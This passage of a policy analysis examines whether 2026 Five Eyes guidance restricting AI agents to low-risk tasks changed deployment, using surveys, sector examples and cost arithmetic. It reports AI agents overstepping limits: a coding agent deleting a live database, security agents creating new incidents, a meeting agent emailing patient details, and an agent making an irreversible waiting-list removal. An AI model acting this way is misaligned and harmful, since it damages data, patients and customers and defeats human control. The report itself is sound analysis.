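According to Khuhro, the system analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, or roughly one second each, compared with about three and a half minutes each over the analysts' 40 hours. These figures don't show how much time CAISO saved, because reviewers still have to make the decisions. Khuhro also gives no rate for dangerous outages that the agents missed. When somebody raised missed events at the conference session he describes, the speakers recommended comparing AI results with established methods and keeping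 people as a second check. This check is weaker if reviewers are short of time and look closely only at the requests the agent flagged.

CAISO's system doesn't fit the strict reading, because a list of out-of-service lines could help an attacker, and approving the wrong two outages together could leave a region short of power. CAISO could answer that the agents approve nothing, but under the strict reading, risk is measured before counting safeguards such as human review. The system fits the staged reading well as a first stage. CAISO could also cite the December 2025 principles, in which CISA and its partners listed optimising maintenance schedules among the ways language models can help infrastructure operators.

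In the same conference session, Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described agents that use conventional software to calculate power flows and then test whether the grid could withstand a further failure after the recommended action. This check outside the model would catch some bad advice, but it depends on current data. Anderson's laboratory warned that stale data could lead to invalid answers and possibly cascading failures.

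American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* describes a presentation by Gupta and Mittal about teams that investigate security alerts. Analysts worked faster when a model summarised, drafted and linked evidence for them, but when the teams asked the agent to make decisions or act on alerts, it created new incidents. Even the read-only work is doubtful under the strict reading, because alerts can contain sensitive details. That work is acceptable under the staged reading, but the new incidents would be a reason against giving the agent more authority.

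Large banks use agents in other parts of their business. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues, writing for the consultancy Deloitte, report that Wells Fargo was developing custom agents with Google and that PNC was using agents to build its mobile app faster. Agents that write code for an app could satisfy even the strict reading of the advice if they see no customer data and can't reach live systems. A bank would have to check what credentials such an agent can find, because PocketOS mistakenly thought its coding agent was confined to a test environment.

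Some hospitals don't know which agents they have. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, in which 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. In the same survey, 72% of respondents said that people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. The share with unapproved agents may be lower, because the question also covered AI tools. The survey was conducted for Imprivata, which sells access controls.

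In 2024, a meeting agent from the transcription service Otter joined a meeting of doctors at an Ontario hospital through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The meeting was plainly sensitive, even though taking minutes looks like low-risk work, so the strict reading of the advice would have excluded the agent. The staged reading would have required somebody to assess it first. The hospital could not apply either reading without knowing that the agent was there.

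Agents that control physical equipment are much harder to judge. Lee of Dragos reported early in 2026 that some companies had begun using agents to make decisions at battery, solar and wind farms, but didn't name them or describe the agents' permissions. If these agents change settings without approval, they breach the advice on the strict reading. They could comply on the staged reading only after a good record in safer roles, and even then the December principles on human control would count against them.

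Most publicly known control-room products leave control decisions to people. Slides from Amazon Web Services (2026) show an agent that presents risks and options to human operators, who assess them and take control actions manually. EPRI (2026), the American power industry's research institute, was exploring whether AI could be used safely with grid alarms, through an application that answers operators' questions in ordinary language. Neither source is evidence that a utility uses such an agent daily.

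### Sector regulators

No regulator in energy, water, health or finance appears to have repeated the guidance's low-risk limit. Australia's financial regulator, APRA, gave the most similar advice in a letter to banks, insurers and pension trustees on 30 April, a day before the guidance came out. APRA (2026) warned that failing to embrace AI "may put businesses at a strategic disadvantage".

APRA was still demanding about controls. It had found that firms' identity and access management hadn't adjusted to AI agents, according to a vendor's summary, *AI Governance for Financial Services in 2026* (2026). *APRA's AI letter*, a note by the law firm Clayton Utz, explains that internal auditors must also become able to assess agents' work and that APRA plans more reviews. APRA supervises these firms and can take action against them, so its letter probably gives an Australian bank a stronger reason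 to fix its agents' access than the Five Eyes guidance does.

The American grid rules contained nothing for or against AI when Alrich wrote in February. He had watched grid security specialists discuss whether the rules could treat agents like employees who have passed a background check and completed the required training. He strongly opposed the idea, because such employees can get full electronic access to grid systems. Treating agents this way would have loosened the rules well beyond what either reading of the guidance supports.

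Water utilities had even less guidance. The consultancy West Yost, where Bochman works, describes the sector's position on generative AI as a "governance vacuum". In health care, Vaidya reports that industry groups were writing their own advice on agents in the absence of federal regulation. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that the Food and Drug Administration had asked for comments on how it might regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The agency's discussion paper creates no duties for hospitals. New York audited its utilities' use of AI and found risk in their "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

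CISA, which coordinates infrastructure security in the United States, could have explained how the limit applies to each sector. In October it published a strategic plan for defending infrastructure, but Geller (2026) reports in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* that the plan mentions AI only briefly. An operator is therefore unlikely to learn from it which power plant tasks count as low-risk.

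## Whether the guidance slowed or changed the use of agents

The guidance could have led organisations to deploy fewer agents, or to deploy as many but control them more tightly, or it could have had no effect visible to outsiders.

If the guidance slowed deployment, growth should have weakened after May 2026, more in the five countries than elsewhere, and some companies should have mentioned the guidance when they postponed projects. Companies following the strict reading would produce this result, especially for jobs like approving invoices. If the guidance changed practice, the number of agents could have kept growing, but more of them should have had their own identities, narrow permissions and approval steps, and company policies or purchasing questionnaires should have cited the agencies. Companies following the staged reading would make roughly these changes. If the guidance had no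 visible effect, deployment and controls should both have followed their earlier trends, and most documents citing it should have come from the agencies themselves or from firms promoting their products or services.

A company that adds an approval step will probably launch its agent later, so a change in practice can look like a slowdown for a few months. An effect of two or three percentage points could also be too small for the available surveys to detect.

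### Deployment before and after May 2026

The best before-and-after figures come from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which surveys American business leaders about AI every quarter. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), published in March, put the share of organisations deploying agents at 54%. In June, KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reported 53%, based on responses from 204 leaders at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion.

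Growth therefore stopped in the quarter of the guidance, but the guidance probably didn't cause this. KPMG questioned people between 28 April and 25 May, so the survey opened three days before publication and closed less than four weeks after it. Few large companies could have read the document, reconsidered a project and cancelled it in that time. The change is also far too small to interpret. With two random samples of 204, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

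1.96 × √(2 × 0.54 × 0.46 / 204) ≈ 0.097, or ten percentage points.

KPMG (2026) reported in September that 62% of organisations were "building, testing, or deploying" agents, up from 53% in March. This counts against a slowdown, but the September wording seems broader. In March, KPMG counted pilots separately from deployment, so a company that was only testing an agent could have been excluded from that figure but included in September's. Even with identical wording, a nine-point rise would be just within the margin of error for samples of this size.

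| KPMG's US survey | Reported share | What the figure counted |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 11% | Organisations that had deployed agents |
| Q3 2025 | 42% | Organisations that had deployed agents |
| Q4 2025 | 26% | Organisations that had deployed agents |
| Q1 2026 | 54% | Deployment, including systems of several agents |
| Q2 2026 | 53% | Deployment |
| Q3 2026 | 62% | Building, testing or deploying |

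In 2025, the share fell from 42% to 26%, then doubled in a single quarter. According to Accounting Today's *Agentic AI deployments more than doubled over 2025*, KPMG thought the fall could reflect people's changing ideas of what an agent is. KPMG's March slides and June release do not define an agent, so one executive may have counted a chatbot with a search tool while another counted only software that acts without approval. The series moves so much without any guidance that it can't be used to detect a modest effect from it. KPMG also sells advice on AI and gains if clients believe their competitors are adopting it, although this would not explain a change from one quarter to the next.

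The figures for multi-agent systems are more informative. The share of companies orchestrating multiple agents rose from 9% to 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026, which is more than sampling error would normally produce. In September, KPMG reported that 25% had deployed multi-agent systems. It compared this with 6% in the previous two quarters, although it had published the 18% figure in June, so it was probably counting a narrower category. Blake (2026), in *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey*, gave the 6% as the figure for "all of 2025" and wrote that adoption had quadrupled in a year. Although the size of the increase is uncertain, large companies were moving towards connected agents, which the agencies had warned about under structural risks.

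KPMG also surveyed 100 leaders in each of three industries between 4 May and 2 June, after the guidance was published. Employee adoption of agents rose from 23% to 56% in banking but fell from 37% to 22% in asset management and private equity. Both industries handle sensitive financial data and had access to the same advice, so the guidance is unlikely to explain why adoption rose in one and fell in the other.

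The consultancy McKinsey has data covering a longer period. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reported in August that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Most of that year came before the guidance, so the comparison is weak evidence for or against an effect. The lack of growth among smaller organisations may reflect caution, but cost is at least as plausible a reason. About a fifth of all respondents said operating costs had constrained their use of AI.

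Surveys of abandoned projects also point to other causes. *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) covers a November report that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. Blake cites a Gartner forecast that companies will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, mainly because of unclear value and governance failures. A forecast can't show what happened in 2026. If the cancellations do happen, almost any of them could be attributed to the agencies' guidance, because "governance failures" is such a broad category.

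Meanwhile, consumers were gaining access to agents with considerable authority. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Some of them may not have used it again after signing up.

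The agencies addressed the guidance to organisations, so these launches don't show whether it slowed or changed the use of agents. Australia's August advice to individuals covers this kind of use, but the Muse figure excludes Australia. An employer's main concern is that staff might connect a work inbox to a personal agent without telling anyone.

### Where the 14.4% figure comes from

Gravitee, a company that sells software for managing agents and the connections between programs, reported that only 14.4% of organisations send agents live with full security approval. This widely repeated figure predates the guidance, so it cannot show whether organisations followed the advice on controls.

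Gravitee published its *State of AI Agent Security 2026* report on 4 February 2026, according to the website Shadow AI Watch. The research firm Opinion Matters surveyed 750 senior technology staff for the report in December 2025. Of these, 500 were in the United States and 250 in Britain, the trade publication IT Brief UK reported. Shadow AI Watch says the executives' answers came from this "separate survey", which implies that Gravitee used at least one other. It is unclear which survey produced the 14.4% figure.

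It is also unclear whether the 14.4% figure counts organisations or agents. Dumbris (2026), in *85.6% of Your Deployed Agents Don't Have Full IT Approval*, explains that 14.4% of organisations had full approval for every agent they ran. But his headline and opening paragraphs treat the remaining 85.6% as a share of agents, and Shadow AI Watch also writes that 14.4% of agents went live with full approval.

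The two readings can differ widely. Suppose 100 organisations run 20 agents each. Fourteen have approved all their agents, and each of the other 86 has left one unapproved. Only 14% of the organisations have full approval, but 1,914 of the 2,000 agents, or about 96%, are approved. Dumbris sells a product that controls agents' connections, so the more alarming reading suits him, but to his credit, he explains the other one.

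Gravitee kept promoting the research, which makes its date easy to get wrong. Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) presented findings by industry in March. In July, the news site CIO Dive carried a release in which Gravitee (2026) repeated that 88% of firms had experienced or suspected an agent-related incident. A reader could reasonably mistake the July release for evidence from after the guidance. The same site carried Gravitee's *More AI agents now work in the US economy* (2026), which makes a claim about the number of agents and describes the company's product for giving them identities.

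The 14.4% figure could serve as a baseline, though it can't show any change after May. If Gravitee asked a similar sample the same question in December 2026, the answers would show whether approval had become more common.

### Permissions, identities and approval steps

Many large companies had already limited their agents before the agencies advised it. In KPMG's March survey, 57% of leaders said a person validated agents' outputs without overseeing every action, and 43% had identified high-risk uses where agents could not make decisions on their own. This restriction on high-risk uses resembles the agencies' limit, but a company could ban autonomous decisions and still let an agent handle sensitive data under supervision.

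Security concerns were also slowing adoption by then. In Okta's *Survey* (2026), 69% of 150 IT and security decision-makers said in January that such concerns were delaying their use of agents. The sample is small, and Okta, which commissioned the study, sells identity software. Still, a company that postponed an agent in June for security reasons may have been following a policy it already had.

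In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% of organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier actions. Another 24% kept a person in the loop for most tasks, and 13% ran fully autonomous agents. The most common arrangement fits the staged reading of the guidance fairly well but conflicts with the strict one, because agents also do riskier work. The survey covers only one point in time, so it does not show that the guidance produced this pattern.

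Controls were weaker once an agent exceeded its scope. In the same survey, only 11% of respondents said the system would automatically block an out-of-scope action, while 38% said the action needed human approval and 24% said it had to be logged, which alone would not have prevented the loss of the PocketOS database.

Companies' identity practices fell far short of the agencies' advice. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey found that 21% of organisations kept a real-time registry of their agents and 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in all environments. Cequence, a security vendor that surveyed companies with KPMG, found that only 34% checked an agent's authorisation when it tried to act. Most relied on periodic reviews or on permissions they had set once, as the company did in the agencies' ticket-sorting scenario. Cequence also warned that abandoned pilots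 were leaving live credentials behind, so a company that cancels an agent out of caution also needs to revoke them.

In its June release, KPMG reported that 61% of organisations had "approval processes" in place. It listed these alongside dashboards and usage limits in a discussion of what AI costs to run, so the figure probably measures approval of spending or general use, not human oversight of an agent's individual actions.

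Written policies are not much better evidence of practice. Blake cites a report by Delinea, another identity vendor, in which 99.7% of IT and security leaders said they had a formal policy on agents' access to data, though companies often didn't enforce these policies with technical controls. A company could copy the guidance into its policy without changing any agent's permissions.

Direct observation avoids this problem. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) used data from the cloud systems of more than 1,200 organisations in the second quarter of 2026 and concluded that adoption had outpaced security "in practically every dimension measured". The organisations use products from Woo's employer, Orca Security, so they may not be typical, and the quarter began a month before the guidance was published. Still, a quarterly audit of agents' permissions would be a better test than asking executives.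 The most useful measure would be the share of agents that can write to live systems, but no regular published series seems to track it.

### Documents and products that cite the guidance

The clearest adopters of the guidance are the agencies that issued it. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) cited it after an agent did what its user wanted by removing another customer from a waiting list, and then couldn't undo the removal. ASD's separate advice on using agents for cyber defence also refers readers to the guidance, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

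Australia's Information Security Manual is the closest thing to an audit checklist. Its September controls address many of the same issues as the guidance and have more authority inside government. If the guidance changed practice anywhere by December, Australian government departments are a likely place. Proving this would require audits from before and after September, and even if they showed a change, the manual might be more responsible for it than the guidance.

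The link to the guidance is weaker outside the agencies. IDM reported that the Governance Institute of Australia's white paper for boards mentions warnings from the Australian Signals Directorate and two financial regulators. Some of the paper's advice matches the guidance, but ordinary corporate governance would lead to much the same advice.

Companies also had older frameworks to follow. In a third Cloud Security Alliance survey, respondents said the strongest influences on their governance of agents were HIPAA, the American health privacy law (43%), NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (37%), and the security standards SOC 2 and ISO 27001 (34%). Only 31% had formally adopted a policy on agents. HIPAA carries penalties, and customers often ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, which probably helps explain their influence. The guidance may eventually have more influence through such frameworks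 than directly.

Most vendors that explicitly linked their products to the guidance did so by matching existing features to the agencies' recommendations, which doesn't show that anyone redesigned a product. No major agent maker appears to have cited the guidance as its reason for changing a default. Anthropic, for instance, moved to automated review in its coding agent partly because users were approving actions out of habit.

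No large private company seems to have published an agent policy or a purchasing questionnaire that cites the guidance. This is only weak evidence that the guidance had no effect, because companies rarely publish such documents. A bank, for example, could have copied many of the agencies' recommendations into its supplier questionnaire without anyone outside knowing.

### Why cause is hard to establish

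If a company narrows its agent's credentials in June, the guidance might be the reason, but its engineers had probably also heard about the PocketOS deletion in April. Its cloud provider may have released a tool that made the change easy, or a customer may have asked about agents in a contract negotiation. The manager who approved the change might not know which of these mattered most.

Other rules arrived at about the same time. In the May alert that described the guidance, Crowell & Moring also listed American procurement requirements, NIST's work on standards, the EU AI Act and China's agent policy, and told clients to expect more compliance demands from all of them. Australian banks had received APRA's letter the day before the guidance came out.

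The agencies also promoted AI for cyber security while advising caution about agents. In other advice for security leaders that May, the Australian Signals Directorate wrote that AI can "significantly enhance cyber security", and in June the agency heads urged organisations to use AI to defend themselves. An organisation that followed all this advice might have bought more AI while restricting its agents.

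Models were also improving, which makes agents useful for more jobs and encourages adoption. Costs had mixed effects, because the price of a given level of capability was falling but agents use a lot of computing. Blake cites a McKinsey estimate that agent workflows need five to thirty times as much computing as chatbot queries, and reports that about 93% of participants in KPMG's third-quarter survey exceeded their AI budgets. Employee resistance to agents rose from 5% to 20% in KPMG's June results, with trust, ethics and extra workload among the main reasons. Deployment could therefore have risen even if the guidance restrained it, or fallen only because of budgets.

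A better test would compare companies in the five countries with companies elsewhere. If deployment rose from 50% to 56% in the five countries and from 50% to 60% in the others, the estimated effect would be

(56 − 50) − (60 − 50) = −4 percentage points.

If each round, before and after, randomly samples n companies per group, the 95% margin of error on the estimated effect is about 1.96/√n when the shares are near 50%. With 200 companies per group, that is 14 points, too wide to distinguish the four-point effect from chance. Reducing the margin to four points would take about 2,400 companies per group in each round, or 9,600 interviews in total. The comparison is also valid only if the two groups were on similar trends before May. And since anyone can read the guidance online, a Japanese company might follow it too, which would make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

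A cheaper approach would be to ask companies whether they had read the guidance and which permissions they changed afterwards, then check a sample of the answers against their access records. The records would be stronger evidence, because people tend to exaggerate how well they follow security advice.

### The cost of delay and the cost of a failure

Advocates of faster adoption have a good case. A company that waits loses the savings from its agent every month to avoid a failure that may never happen. The people doing the job now also make mistakes, pay fraudulent invoices and miss urgent messages, so agents should be compared with them rather than with perfection. In security work, delay can itself be dangerous. EY's *The reckoning over AI cost and value has begun* (2026) frames the choice for executives as the costs of action against "the price of inaction". That is fair, though EY advises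 companies on AI and profits when they act.

There is also some evidence that companies would lose benefits by delaying. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity, and 32% said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents. Advocates of adoption can also argue that companies learn by using agents, so those that wait a year may lose more than that year's savings.

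The evidence for company-wide gains is much weaker. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37% of respondents attributed any effect on operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier, and that only about 6% worked at companies with large gains. These figures cover all AI, not just agents, and some companies may be investing now for later returns. But the figures suggest that an average company would lose less by waiting a few months than the advocates claim.

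What a company does with the delay matters most. Take the invoice agent again, which saves $200,000 a year and could lose $5 million to fraud. Assume that the yearly chance of fraud is 3% with broad access, and 0.5% after three months spent narrowing its credentials and testing an approval step. Ignoring the cost of that work, the expected gains in the first year are

- starting at once with broad access: 200,000 − 0.03 × 5,000,000 = $50,000
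- starting after three months with safeguards: 0.75 × (200,000 − 0.005 × 5,000,000) = $131,250
- not using the agent: $0

On these assumptions the three-month delay is easily worth it. But once a company has put the safeguards in place and tested them, each further year without the agent costs it an expected $175,000. This is the advocates' best argument against the strict reading, because the agencies tell organisations to be cautious until standards mature and don't say when that will be.

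The answer depends on the numbers used. If the chance of fraud were 5% even after safeguards, using the agent would lose $50,000 a year on average, and the company should leave the job to people. Nobody has reliable estimates of these probabilities. An average also doesn't show the risk of ruin. Even if the expected return looks good, a business with $1 million in reserve may not survive a $5 million loss.

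An agent's mistakes can also harm people outside the company. A customer whose bank details leak gets little or none of the $200,000, so a company that counts only its own money will take too much risk. Delay can harm outsiders too. If an agent could offer cancelled hospital appointments to waiting patients within minutes, keeping it switched off would leave some of those appointments empty. A hospital could reasonably accept more risk of a booking error to fill them than a company should accept to save a clerk's time, provided that staff can restore a patient's place on the list.
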